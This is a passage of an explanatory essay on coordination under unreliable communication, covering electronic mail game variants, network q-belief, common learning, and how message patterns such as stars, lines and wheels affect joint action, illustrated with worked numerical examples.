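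An extra person can also help, even if the action does not need her. De Jaegher considers four people, any three of whom are enough for the action to succeed. He raises the loss from acting in vain to 8 so that Ann still has a reason to wait for a reply. With two stages, the chance that at least three act is 99.8%.

### Why longer exchanges can help

In *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game* (2015), De Jaegher turns this into a general result. Here the news comes from outside the group, as if an organiser who takes no part herself wrote separately to each member. Everyone who hears forwards the message to all the others, they forward what they receive, and so on until a deadline. If there are I people, stage t has room for

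I × (I − 1)^(t − 1)

messages. For three people that is 3, 6, 12 and 24 over the first four stages. For ten people, it is 10, 90, 810 and 7,290.

De Jaegher then works out which events people can safely act on. He builds each event from one or more of what he calls *brooms*. A broom's handle is a single path from the organiser to one person at the second-to-last stage, and its bristles are that person's messages to everyone else at the last stage. If all the messages in a broom arrive, everyone has received something at one of the last two stages. A group can require one particular broom, several together, or any one of several.

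A broom has to run all the way to the deadline because people cannot ignore information they know is coming. Suppose Ann, Bob and Clare have three stages but agree to use the two-stage plan that relies on Bob and to disregard whatever arrives at the third. If Bob then sees Clare's acknowledgement at the third stage but not Ann's, he thinks there is a 0.53 chance that his confirmation never reached Ann. She will stay out if it didn't, so he stays out too. The agreement breaks down, although all three would have been better off keeping to it.

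Each added stage makes every handle one message longer, so any particular broom is less likely to arrive complete, but it also multiplies the number of brooms by I − 1. With three people, there are three brooms for two stages, six for three and twelve for four. If any one broom is enough, the larger number can outweigh the longer handles.

De Jaegher proves two things from this. First, a longer exchange can make joint action possible where a single stage cannot. Suppose the action needs Ann, Bob, Clare and Daniel, and each hears from the organiser with probability 0.9. With one stage, someone who has heard is only 0.9³ = 73% sure that the other three have too, so nobody acts. With a second stage, and a rule that any message is enough to act on, even someone whose only message is a copy forwarded by one other person is 94% sure that everyone has heard. All four then act on 99.8% of opportunities.

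In Monderer and Samet's terms, the second stage raises the strongest common belief the group can reach from 0.73 to 0.94. When two people take turns writing, the strongest common belief they can reach with a deadline is 0.9, however late the deadline is.

The second result covers groups that could already act after one stage. If losses are rare enough and each person asks for no more than I − 2 messages, any longer exchange gives a higher chance of joint action than a single stage, and the chance does not fall towards zero as the exchange gets longer. De Jaegher does not prove that each extra stage improves on the one before. He warns that with three people and a loss probability of 0.3, two stages are better than one or three. But working out every case gives a 34% chance of joint action with one stage, 84% with two and 87% with three, so the third stage helps slightly.

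### Agreeing on what is enough

These gains all depend on people expecting one another to act on very little information. For three people and two stages, De Jaegher counts eighteen sets of rules that could be an equilibrium if messages are rarely lost and acting alone carries a heavy penalty. Under the best set, any one of the three brooms is enough for people to act, while the worst requires all three. If everyone else is waiting for every message, nobody can do better by acting on just one.

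Some of these rules give a person unearned importance. In the first equilibrium above, Bob knows nothing that Ann did not tell him, but nobody acts without hearing from him. De Jaegher calls someone in this position a pseudo-expert. The group can also settle on requiring confirmations about five people when four would be enough for the action. Longer exchanges allow more of these habits because they create more messages for people to insist on.

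De Jaegher could not find a theoretical reason to rule these equilibria out. He had shown that long exchanges between two people unravel when messages are voluntary and people can bluff, but De Jaegher and Rosenkranz found that larger groups can remain stuck sending needless confirmations under the same conditions.

This makes it hard to draw practical advice from the 2015 result. People often take the electronic mail game to support strict rules, such as a military practice of acknowledging a command once and saying nothing more. De Jaegher suggests that the opposite may hold for large groups, and that activists who keep retweeting calls to action may be more likely to succeed because the calls reach people in so many ways. That seems right where people already treat one recent call as enough to act on. But if each activist wants to see that everyone else has confirmed, more retweets only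 add to the confirmations they wait for.

### Where Rubinstein's result survives

Other economists have added people to the electronic mail game and found that nobody acts. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) considers people who meet publicly but never all at once. At each stage, a random sample of the population, smaller than the number of people needed for the action, learns whether the previous meeting took place. Either everyone in the sample hears or nobody does, and the meetings go on until one fails.

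Suppose the action needs Ann, Bob and Clare, and two of them, drawn afresh each time, attend each meeting. Ann goes to the fourth meeting with Bob and never hears of another. If the fifth was held, she had a two-in-three chance of being at it, so her not hearing suggests that it failed. The probability that it did is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 × 0.143) = 0.7,

where 0.143 is the chance that someone who misses one meeting will never be called to a later one. So if the three had agreed to act after attending a fourth or later meeting, Ann would be at most 30% sure that Clare had been to one. She would stay out, and the same argument defeats any other number they might choose.

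Peter Coles (2009) lets Ann write to several people who cannot write to each other. She sends a second message only when everyone has confirmed the first, a third only when everyone has confirmed the second, and so on without end. Here extra people make the doubts worse. Suppose Bob has confirmed Ann's first message and hears nothing more. Either Ann did not get both confirmations, or she did and her second message to Bob got lost. She gets both with probability 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, so the chance that she is missing one is

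0.27 / (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.1) = 0.79.

With only two people it was 0.53. Bob also has no way to find out which confirmation failed, since Clare cannot write to him.

De Jaegher attributes the difference between his results and these to the restrictions on who can tell whom. In Morris's model the news passes along a single chain of meetings, and in Coles's everything passes through Ann, so if a message is lost, the news has no other route. De Jaegher's 2007 paper supports this explanation. When each person can write only to the next one in a fixed order, the group again needs every message.

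The restrictions are probably not the whole explanation, though. De Jaegher's exchanges have a deadline, unlike those that Morris and Coles describe. He notes in the 2007 paper that if his exchange went on forever, people who wait for particular messages would always want one more and would never act. The deadline lets them stop asking for another message, and the extra routes make a later deadline an advantage.

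Coles also found that the payoffs matter. In another version of his model, Ann gains or loses separately for each partner but must decide once whether to act with all of them. Suppose she has three partners who each act on her message, and two have replied. If she acts, she is sure to gain 2 from those two and loses an average of 1.63 on the silent one. The gain is larger than the average loss, so one missing reply no longer stops her.

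### Losses that happen together

So far, messages have been lost independently of each other. Real messages often fail together, because they go through the same server or leave in the same van. Coles and Shorrer (2012) show in *Correlation in the multiplayer electronic mail game* that such correlation can let people act even without extra routes. When someone cannot tell which message failed, the messages that arrived help her work out which one did.

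Suppose Ann writes to Bob and Clare, and each message fails with probability 0.1, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. One way this can happen is that eight times in ten the messages share a single link and either both arrive or both fail, and otherwise they travel separately. If Bob hears, the probability that Clare has heard is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

If each message fails with probability ε and the correlation between failures is ρ, a person who hears the message should have confidence 1 − ε × (1 − ρ) that the other has heard it too. With ε = 0.1, that confidence is 0.9 if losses are independent and 0.98 if ρ = 0.8. Correlation also makes not hearing stronger evidence that the other person missed the message. With ρ = 0.8, someone who later learns that she missed a message should think it 82% likely that the other person missed it as well, instead of 10%.

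Now let Bob and Clare reply to Ann, but not write to each other, and let their replies fail independently. Ann gets Bob's reply and not Clare's. With independent losses, Bob's reply is no evidence about Clare, so Ann is 47% sure that Clare has heard. With correlated losses, Bob's reply raises the chance that Clare got her message to 0.98, and after allowing for the missing reply it is

(0.98 × 0.1) / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.83.

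This is above the threshold, so Ann can act on a single reply. The sum is the same as when Ann's messages were more reliable than Bob's replies. Coles and Shorrer similarly explain that correlation strengthens the messages from one side, and that this imbalance lets people act after a minimum number of confirmations. In this example the correlation has to be at least 0.76.

If neither replies, Ann should conclude that her messages failed. She would see a 9% chance that both had heard, compared with 22% if losses were independent.

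The next table shows how often all three act, depending on what they can send and on whether Ann's first two messages tend to fail together.

| What they can send | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann writes to both, and nobody replies | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Bob and Clare also reply to Ann | 0 | 0.87 |
| Everyone forwards to everyone | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The zero arises because, with independent losses, Ann needs both replies before she will act. Bob is then only 0.9³ = 73% sure that Clare has heard and that both replies will arrive, so he doesn't act, and neither does anyone else. With correlated losses, one reply is enough for Ann, so Bob is 97% confident.

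In the last row the correlation does harm. Forwarding gives the news a second route when the first fails, but it helps less if Ann's two messages tend to fail together, because then nobody has the news to forward. Sending extra copies also helps less when failures are correlated. If Ann sends Bob two independent copies of a message, at least one reaches him 99% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.8 between them this falls to 92%. Activists who all use one platform may therefore have fewer separate routes than the number of retweets suggests, but those who see the call can be surer that the others have seen it too.

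## Following beliefs across a large network

De Jaegher's groups needed everyone, or nearly everyone, to act, but often people need only their neighbours to act. Suppose that Ann, Bob, Clare and many others keep shops along a street, and each must decide whether to open late tonight. Opening late pays if there are customers and the shops on both sides open late too. Whether a shop ten doors away opens makes no difference to Ann's takings.

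Ann's decision depends on what people further up the street believe. Bob, next door, will open only if he expects Clare to, and Clare will open only if she expects Daniel to. Ann's confidence that Bob will open therefore depends on his confidence in Clare, which depends on hers in Daniel, and so on up the street.

Common q-belief is too strict a test here because it requires each person to be confident about everyone, while Ann only needs to be 80% sure about the two shops beside hers. On a long enough street, some shopkeeper will have heard only discouraging news and will stay shut, so nobody can be 80% sure that the whole street will open.

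### The model

Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study this problem on a network with infinitely many people. The state is the same for everyone and is good or bad with equal probability. Each person gets one private signal about it, which is right with probability p, independently of the others' signals. People then pass their signals on honestly, and no message gets lost, so each person learns every signal within r steps of her. Everyone then decides at the same time whether to act. Acting succeeds only if the state is good and every neighbour acts, and the payoffs are as before.

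Suppose the threshold is 0.8, as in the running example, and signals are right 80% of the time. On a street, r = 10 means Ann sees her own signal and those of the ten shops on each side, 21 in all. As r grows, everyone becomes almost certain of the state and neighbours see almost the same evidence, so it seems they should be able to act together.

### Network q-belief

Rospuskova and colleagues define a chain of beliefs that runs from neighbour to neighbour:

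- At level 1, a person gives the good state a probability of at least q.
- At level 2, she gives a probability of at least q to the state being good *and* all her neighbours being at level 1.
- At each later level, she gives a probability of at least q to the state being good and all her neighbours being at the level before.

A person has *network q-belief* if she is at every level. This is the same as common q-belief if everyone is everyone else's neighbour, and weaker on any other network.

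On a street with r = 1, Ann sees three signals, her own and one from each side. If two of the three are good, the odds of a good state are 4 to 1, and she just reaches level 1. If all three are good, the odds are 64 to 1. She also knows that each neighbour has seen at least two good signals, so she is at level 2 with a confidence of 0.98. With two good signals, at least one neighbour reaches level 1 only if a signal Ann cannot see is good. Her confidence is then at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, too low for level 2.

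So only people with three good signals reach level 2. For Ann to reach level 3, both of her neighbours would need three good signals, and each has one signal that she cannot see. Her confidence is 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.63, which is below 0.8, so nobody reaches level 3 and nobody has network 0.8-belief.

Like common q-belief, network q-belief can be defined more briefly without the list, but here each person has her own event, such as "Ann has seen three good signals". A collection of these events is self-sustaining if, whenever a person's event happens, she believes with probability at least q that the state is good and all her neighbours' events happen too. A person has network q-belief exactly when her event in some self-sustaining collection happens.

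Rospuskova and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for people to act whenever they have network q-belief, and that nobody acts without it in any equilibrium. If network q-belief is impossible, everyone therefore stays out.

### Why the street stays shut

Seeing further does not help the people on the street. If r = 10 and all 21 of Ann's signals are good, the odds of a good state are more than four trillion to one. Bob sees 20 of those signals too, so Ann knows that he is also almost certain, but she still stays shut.

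Ann's shop is shop 0, and the shops up the street from hers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. She cannot see the signals from shop 11 onwards, so she cannot rule out that they are all bad.

1. Shop 11 sees ten good signals and eleven bad ones. Its owner thinks the state is probably bad and stays shut.
2. The owner of shop 10 sees all but one of shop 11's signals. If the state is good, the missing signal still has a 0.2 chance of being bad, and shop 11 would then stay shut. So the owner of shop 10 is at most 80% confident, and stays shut too.
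3. The owner of shop 9 sees all but one of shop 10's signals. The missing one has a 0.2 chance of being bad, which would put shop 10 in the position just described. Shop 9 stays shut.
4. The same step applies to shop 8, shop 7 and so on, until it reaches Bob in shop 1 and then Ann.

A larger r only makes the chain longer. However many signals Ann and Bob have seen, Bob has one that Ann lacks, and the chance that it is bad is still 0.2. The same argument works whatever Ann's own signals are, if one imagines bad signals far enough up the street. Rospuskova and colleagues compare the argument to the electronic mail game, with distance along the street in place of the number of messages.

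Their general theorem concerns any network that contains a *bottleneck*. This is a path on which each person sees at most m signals that the previous person does not, and which is long enough for the people at its two ends to have no signals in common. Nobody in the network ever acts if

q > 1 − (1 − p)^m.

On the street, m = 1 and the right-hand side is 0.8. The argument also covers the running example, whose threshold is exactly 0.8. A person who has seen a finite number of signals is never quite certain of the state, so her confidence stays just below 0.8.

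If the street has shops on both sides, each step brings two new signals. The theorem then rules out joint action only for thresholds above 0.96, where the loss from failure is more than 24 times the gain from success.

A single bottleneck stops the entire network if people need *every* neighbour. Suppose a town has a busy centre and one long road with shops in single file. The shops on the road never open, so the shop at the junction, which needs its neighbour on the road, never opens either. Its neighbours in the centre then stay shut, and so do theirs, and so on through the centre. If the shop at the junction could open without its neighbour on the road, doubt would not spread from the road to the centre.

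### Why a grid can open

When the shops are arranged in a grid of streets and avenues, each has four neighbours. Ann sees every shop within r blocks, measured along the streets. These shops form a diamond containing 2r² + 2r + 1 signals, which is 221 for r = 10. Bob, one block away, then sees 200 of the same signals and 21 that Ann cannot see. In general, he sees 2r + 1 signals that she cannot, a number that grows with r.

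Ann cannot predict any single signal with more than 80% confidence, but she can predict the average of many. The table shows the chance, if the state is good, that fewer than 70% of the signals that Bob has but Ann doesn't are good.

| Radius r | On the street | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 50 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.03% |

The obvious rule, to open if at least 70% of the signals one has seen are good, does not work even here. Suppose r = 10 and Ann is just at the limit, with 155 good signals out of 221, including all 21 that Bob cannot see. The 200 signals they share contain only 134 good ones, so Bob reaches 155 only if all 21 of his other signals are good. The chance of that is under 1%, so Ann does not open. The people one step inside the limit then have reason to doubt that she will open, and this doubt spreads to others.

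Rospuskova and colleagues avoid this with a stricter rule. They define a *test region* as any area that everyone in some group can see. A person acts only if good signals are common enough in *every* test region within her view, with an allowance that exempts small ones. The area that Ann and Bob share is a test region, so if Ann meets the rule, that area has enough good signals. With a 70% standard and no allowance, it would have at least 140. If it had exactly 140, Bob would need at least 15 good signals among his 21 new ones to reach 155, which has an 89% chance.

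Bob also has to pass the test in all his other regions, and so does each of Ann's other neighbours. On the grid, one person's view contains at most (2r + 1)⁴ test regions. As r increases, this number grows much more slowly than the chance of a failure in any one large region shrinks. For a large enough r, the rule is therefore self-sustaining at any q below 1, and almost everyone meets it when the state is good. Rospuskova and colleagues call this *network common learning*. Their theorem doesn't give the required size of r, and the counts for r = 10 suggest that it may have to be much larger than 10.

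Their rule also helps on the street if the threshold is low enough. Each of Ann's two neighbours there sees one signal that she cannot. If both of these signals are good, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, both neighbours meet the rule whenever she does. So with a large r, people on the street can act together at any threshold below 0.64. For example, reducing the loss from failure from 4 to 1.5 would lower the threshold to 0.6. Neither argument shows what happens at thresholds between 0.64 and 0.8.

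### Networks that neither theorem covers

The theorem about the grid applies to any network that meets three conditions:

- **Large differences between neighbours.** If a test region makes up a sizeable share of what Ann sees, Bob either sees all of it or misses a number of signals at least proportional to r.
- **Not too many test regions.** Their number grows more slowly than exponentially as r increases.
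- **Similar views.** Nobody sees more than a fixed multiple of the number of signals that anyone else sees.

The street theorem needs a bottleneck where the number of new signals at each step stays below a fixed limit, however large r is. Many networks satisfy neither this condition nor those of the grid theorem. In a tree that keeps branching, Bob sees many signals that Ann does not, so there is no bottleneck. The grid theorem does not apply either, because every single person on the edge of Ann's view is a test region and the number of such people grows exponentially. The obstacle may be only in the method of proof, since predictions about so many signals should be very accurate.

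Rospuskova and colleagues also leave open whether small local changes could affect network common learning. For example, if everyone on a network gained links to the people two steps away, its overall shape would stay the same, but nobody has shown that common learning would still occur.

### Learning over time

Distance in a large network plays the role that time plays in an older theory. *Common Learning* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2008) considers two people who each receive a private signal about an unknown fact every day. Both eventually become almost certain of the fact. The paper proves that the fact also becomes common q-belief for every q below 1, which is called *common learning*, if there are finitely many possible signals and each day's pair of signals is independent of the other days'.

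The proof shows that people with unusual evidence expect others to have more usual evidence. A numerical example from Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, has two possible signals, 0 and 1. In one of its states, each signal comes up half the time, and Ann's and Bob's signals agree on three days out of four. Suppose Ann has seen a 0 on 60% of days. She then expects Bob to have seen one on

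0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

of his days. She also expects him to think, on average, that she has seen a 0 on only 52.5% of hers.

Once enough days have passed, the event "we have both seen roughly the expected mix of signals" is self-sustaining, because someone whose own mix only just qualifies expects the other person's to qualify easily. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, someone who only just falls within an event thinks the other person is more likely to be outside it.

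Common learning can fail if the number of possible signals is unlimited. In an earlier version of the paper, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2006) construct a case where Ann knows the fact from the start and Bob becomes surer of it over time. But every day they receive numbers that behave like message counts in the electronic mail game. Whatever the numbers, one of them thinks there is at least an even chance that the other is a step closer to the case where Bob is almost sure of the opposite.

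Common learning fails on the street even though the shops have only two possible signals. One reason is that the signals are not independent from one step to the next. If r grows by one each day, Ann and Bob see the same signals on different days. When r reaches 11, Bob sees shop 12 for the first time, and Ann sees it the next day. At any moment, each has therefore seen only one signal that the other hasn't, whereas in Cripps and colleagues' model the difference grows day by day.

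Messages break independence in a similar way, since what Bob writes today depends on what he received yesterday. An arrangement to write can therefore prevent common learning, as it did with Ann's undated notes. Steiner and Stewart (2008) show in *Communication Can Destroy Common Learning* that endless confirmations can also prevent it, even if all of them arrive. This can happen when messages in one direction take exactly one day, messages in the other take a random time, and neither person knows which direction is slow.

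People can also have evidence that never distinguishes some possibilities, however long they wait. In Cripps's example with four states, Ann's signals never distinguish state 1 from state 2, and Bob's never distinguish state 1 from state 3. Suppose the state is 2. Bob eventually learns this, and Ann learns that it is 1 or 2, so both know that it is not 3. But Ann cannot rule out state 1, and in state 1 Bob could not rule out state 3. They therefore commonly learn only that the state is not 4. This applies Aumann's test, which collects states one person at a time, to what people can learn in the long run. Cripps's result assumes that every combination of two people's signals has some chance of occurring.

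### When any choice will do

The grid does not always do better than the street. Suppose the shopkeepers must choose between two days for their weekly closing and want only to close on the same day as their neighbours. There is no state to learn about, and nobody has a prior preference for either day. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026) study this case in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*. In their model, people can send messages up to distance r before they choose.

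The shopkeepers can solve the problem by using leaders. They divide the street into blocks of 2r + 1 shops, and the shopkeeper in the middle of each block tosses a coin and tells the others the result. Neighbours within a block always match, while neighbours on either side of a boundary match half the time. On the grid, the blocks can be squares with r + 1 shops on each side, so that the leader's message reaches the corners.

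| | Share of neighbouring pairs that cross a boundary | Share that fail to match when r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 1/(2r + 1) | 2.4% |
| Grid | 1/(r + 1) | 4.5% |

No strategy does better on the street than using leaders. Two shops that are 2r + 1 doors apart have no message in common, so their choices are independent and differ half the time. Whenever they differ, at least one of the 2r + 1 neighbouring pairs between them also differs. The average neighbouring pair therefore fails to match at least 1/(4r + 2) of the time, which is the rate the leaders achieve. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove this for a street that closes into a ring.

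In general, people can match well if the network divides into communities of radius r with few links between them, a property mathematicians call *amenability*. On a branching tree, any community has at least as many links to outsiders as it has members, so using leaders does not work well there. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that no other plan can do much better. If some plan leaves a share x of neighbouring pairs unmatched, it must be possible to divide the network into such communities by cutting at most a share 4√x of its links. Where every division cuts at least half the links, at least 1 pair in 64 therefore fails to match, however large r is and however willing people are to follow the plan. This minimum is low, but on the street and the grid the share of unmatched pairs can fall to zero as r grows. Many models of social networks are closer to the tree, because friends' friends soon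 lead to a large part of the population.

A community can follow its leader only if its members want to. Someone at a boundary might have more neighbours in the next community than in her own, and she would follow that community's leader instead if she overheard him. Leaders can prevent this by writing privately to their own members. If all messages are public, people can still match well on networks with few links between communities, but the guarantee is weaker by a factor equal to the largest number of neighbours anyone has.

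Boundaries have different effects in the two problems. A shopkeeper at a boundary between closing days still matches the neighbour on her own side, so she has no reason to change and the mismatch doesn't spread. A shopkeeper who is open late next to a closed shop loses 4 and would rather close, which puts the next shop in the same position. Having few boundaries therefore helps little when each person needs all her neighbours. Each person must think it sufficiently unlikely that she is at a boundary, which is possible on the grid because there are many signals she doesn't see.

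### Averages of what others expect

Suppose the shopkeepers have already agreed to open, and each must now choose what share of her staff to bring in. The right share is 1 if the state is good and 0 if it is bad, but each shopkeeper also wants her share to be close to those that certain others choose. Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, show that one can follow beliefs through such a network by repeated averaging.

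Three people have shared all their evidence but still disagree because they began with different priors. Ann gives the good state a probability of 0.9, Bob 0.6 and Clare 0.3, and all of them know this. Ann cares equally about matching Bob and Clare, Bob cares only about matching Ann, and Clare cares equally about matching Ann and Bob.

Each person's own estimate is their first-order expectation. Ann's second-order average expectation is the average estimate of the people she wants to match, (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45. Bob wants to match only Ann, so his is her estimate, 0.9. Each person's third-order average expectation is the average of the second-order expectations of the people they want to match, and so on.

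| Order | Ann | Bob | Clare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each order is one more step through the network. One can picture a walker who starts at Ann and moves at each step to someone whom the current person wants to match, with probabilities equal to the weights. After many steps, the walker is at Ann's shop 4/9 of the time, at Bob's 3/9 and at Clare's 2/9, wherever the walk began. The limit is the average of the three estimates with these weights:

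4/9 × 0.9 + 3/9 × 0.6 + 2/9 × 0.3 = 0.67.

Ann has the largest weight because Bob cares only about her. The weights are each person's eigenvector centrality, a standard measure of importance in a network. If all three care far more about matching others than about being right, each will bring in 67% of their staff.

The same procedure works with private information, but it requires a larger network. Suppose the three share a prior of 0.5, and each has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The walker now moves between pairs of a person and a signal, such as "Bob with a good signal". The probability of a step is the weight the first person puts on the second, times the probability she gives to the second having that signal.

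If Ann's signal is good, her estimate is 0.8. She gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to Bob's signal being good as well, so she expects his estimate to be

0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61.

Her third-order figure is 0.54 and her fourth is 0.51. These figures fall towards the prior of 0.5, and would rise towards it if her signal were bad. Golub and Morris prove that with a common prior, the limit is the prior expectation for any network and any private signals.

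The more Ann cares about matching, the further along this sequence she has to look. If matching and being right matter equally, she brings in 68% of her staff after a good signal. If matching has nine-tenths of the weight, she brings in 54%, although she is still 80% sure that the state is good.

These averages are easier to use than network q-belief because Ann can calculate what she expects of Bob and of Clare separately and then average the two.

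People's mistakes about one another can add up along the network too. Golub and Morris show that if each person thinks the people she wants to match are slightly more optimistic than she is, the common choice can end up near the highest estimate anyone could hold, even if nobody is very optimistic at the start.

Private information also matters in the limit when people have different priors. Suppose Ann and Bob want to match only each other. Ann's prior for the good state is 0.9, and her signal is right 99% of the time. Bob's prior is 0.3, and his signal is right 70% of the time. Each knows the other's prior and how accurate the other's signal is, but not what that signal shows. As matching comes to outweigh everything else, both choose about 0.34, close to Bob's prior, even if Ann is almost certain that the state is good.

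Bob expects Ann's excellent signal to lead her to the truth, so his forecast of her estimate is close to his own estimate. That estimate depends heavily on his prior because his signal is weak. Ann knows this and has to move toward his prior. Golub and Morris call this the "tyranny of the least-informed". It requires one person to be much less informed than the others, but the others' signals can be arbitrarily accurate.

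## Choosing who should tell whom

The street the shopkeepers lived on determined who could tell whom. Someone who wants a group to act together can often choose who writes to whom, and one pattern of messages can succeed where another with the same number fails.

### Star, line and wheel

Suppose Ann sees an opportunity that needs her, Bob and Clare, and all three know in advance which pattern of messages she will use. In a star, Ann writes to Bob and Clare. In a line, she writes to Bob, and he writes to Clare. A wheel adds a message from Clare to Ann, who waits for it before acting. The table also includes two versions of the star that use four messages. It shows how confident each person would be after receiving every message the pattern requires, if the others kept to the plan.

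| Pattern | Messages | Ann | Bob | Clare | Chance that all three act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Line | 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Wheel | 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Star, with a reply from each | 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Star, with each message sent twice | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The star, the line and the wheel all just exceed the threshold of 0.8, but they expose different people to risk. Ann hears nothing back in the star or the line, so she gains only 0.05 on average per opportunity. In the wheel she acts only when she is certain, and gains 0.73. Bob's gain falls from 0.45 in the star or the line to about 0.05 in the wheel, because two more messages have to arrive after he gets his. The line is at least as good as the star for everyone, and better for Clare, who knows when she gets the message that Bob has the news. But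 the star is quicker, and Ann does not have to rely on Bob to pass the news on.

De Jaegher and Rosenkranz work out which patterns are efficient, meaning that no other pattern would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. They consider only patterns in which people need every message. If messages always arrive but cost something to send, any pattern in which each person hears exactly once is efficient. If messages are free but unreliable, only lines and wheels are efficient. If messages have a small cost and are somewhat unreliable, the star is efficient again, because changing it into a line would make Bob pay for a message. Mixtures in which the news travels down a line and the last person tells everyone who remains are also efficient in this case.

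### Repeating a message or confirming it

Ann may feel safer if Bob and Clare both reply, but if she waits for both, nobody acts. As before, Bob and Clare are each only 73% sure that the other three messages will arrive, so they stay out, and so does she.

If Ann instead uses the same four messages to write to Bob and Clare twice each, all three act on 98% of opportunities. She gains 0.90 on average, and Bob and Clare gain 0.94 each. Requiring a reply adds another message that must arrive, while sending a second copy makes it more likely that the recipient hears from her.

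The difference grows with the size of the group. If the action also needs Daniel, Ann has three people to reach, and the plain star gives her a confidence of only 0.73. Sending each message twice raises it to 0.99³ = 0.97. Ann can act in a group of up to three people with one copy of each message, 23 with two copies, and 224 with three.

Chwe distinguished repeating from confirming in a 1995 working paper, *Strategic reliability of communication networks*. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz report that he listed two ways of reducing the risk of acting alone, reconfirmation and redundancy. He used "redundancy" to mean sending an identical message several times, whereas they use it to mean sending the same news by several routes, which is how De Jaegher's larger groups overcame their losses.

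According to De Jaegher, Chwe's paper also compared a star with a line. Its sender does not act, and the two recipients can each take one of two actions or stay out. Messages can be garbled or lost. Depending on the numbers, the star, the line or both can be equilibria, and when both are, which one each person prefers also depends on the numbers. Garbling plausibly explains this. In a line, if Bob receives a garbled message from Ann, he passes the mistake on, and he and Clare do the wrong thing together. In a star, Clare would probably do the right thing alone. Which is worse depends on how much people lose in each case.

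Bala and Goyal (2000), in *A strategic analysis of network reliability*, reach a similar conclusion about lasting links. They find that efficient networks stay connected after losing any one link when links are unreliable and moderately expensive and the society is large. In a comparable model in which links never fail, people typically settle on networks with only one path between any two of them.

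Repeating a message helps less if the copies tend to fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.8, Ann would be only 77% sure that everyone in the group of four had heard after she wrote to each person twice. She can act only if the correlation is below about 0.69. If she thinks it is higher, she should send the second copy by a different channel or through a different person.

Replies can still help Ann decide whom to write to again. Suppose that in the group of four, everyone replies to each message they get from her, and she writes once more to anyone she has not heard back from. The others act if they have heard from her, and she acts if she has heard back from all three. Each of them gets a reply through to her with probability 1 − 0.19² = 0.96, so all four act on 90% of opportunities. Anyone who acts is at least 84% confident that the others will too.

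This plan takes slightly more messages on average than sending everything twice, and the four act together less often. Ann still gains slightly more, 0.90 instead of 0.85, because she never acts in vain, but the others gain only 0.52 instead of 0.89. Asking for replies therefore makes most sense when a failed attempt would harm the sender much more than anyone else.

### Patterns that a group cannot leave

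In the running example, a group that insisted on replies from everyone would never act, so its members would see that something was wrong. But when messages are more reliable, a wasteful pattern can work well enough that a group keeps using it. If the loss probability were 0.05, the star with replies would let Ann, Bob and Clare act on 81% of opportunities. The wheel would let them act on 86% with one fewer message, and all three would gain more from it.

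Two people can escape a wasteful exchange if one skips ahead and the other understands why, as Bob could when he received a confirmation of a message he had never sent. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz show that this often fails with three people. To move from the star with replies to the wheel, Ann would have to write only to Bob. But Bob would receive his usual message, so he would reply to Ann instead of writing to Clare. Clare would hear nothing, as on any day without an opportunity. Neither could tell that Ann was trying to change the pattern.

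In a group of four, people may notice that something has changed and still not know what to do. If Ann writes to Bob unexpectedly, he may tell Clare and assume that she will tell Daniel. But Clare may assume that Bob has already told Daniel.

People avoid some wasted messages even without a signal. Since sending a message has a cost, someone who plans to stay out because she missed a message she needed will not write to anyone. Any message from Clare therefore shows that she has received everything she needed so far, and nobody has to ask her for separate confirmations. In a group of three, this limits the number of unconfirmed messages to six, however long the exchange, while the number of possible messages doubles at every stage.

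De Jaegher and Rosenkranz suggest three remedies for the waste that remains. Someone can take the lead and write, for example, "Tell Clare, and ask her to tell me." People can meet, so that everyone sees who is there. Or the group can have fixed rules about who speaks to whom. They think this may be one reason why some firms introduced days without internal email, and they see it as an argument for hierarchies at work.

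The first remedy weakens the argument for hierarchy. In the model, a message can convey only that there is an opportunity and whom the news has passed through. Real colleagues can write more than that, so they need to agree on a pattern only once, and nobody has to be in charge afterwards. The result is therefore a better argument for agreeing on the pattern in advance than for hierarchy.

Which rules to set depends on how people treat the messages they get. If they insist on particular confirmations before acting, De Jaegher advises telling them on a "need to know" basis. Those who hold the information first check among themselves that the opportunity is real, then tell only the people needed for the action, who have little chance to question one another. If people will act on any recent message, the organiser should let them "spread the word" for as long as possible. An organiser who does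 not know which kind of people she is dealing with can allow a single round of messages and repeat her own message within it, so that there is no confirmation to wait for.

### People who need different numbers of others

So far, the group has needed everyone to take part, and only one person has had news. Before a protest or a strike, each person knows only whether she is willing to take part herself, and people differ in how many others they want to join them. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) gives each person a *participation threshold*, the smallest number of participants, including her, at which she would join. This is a number of people, unlike the confidence threshold q. People tell their network neighbours their thresholds, and no message gets lost. Each person also knows which of her neighbours talk to one another, and she joins only if she is certain that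 enough others will.

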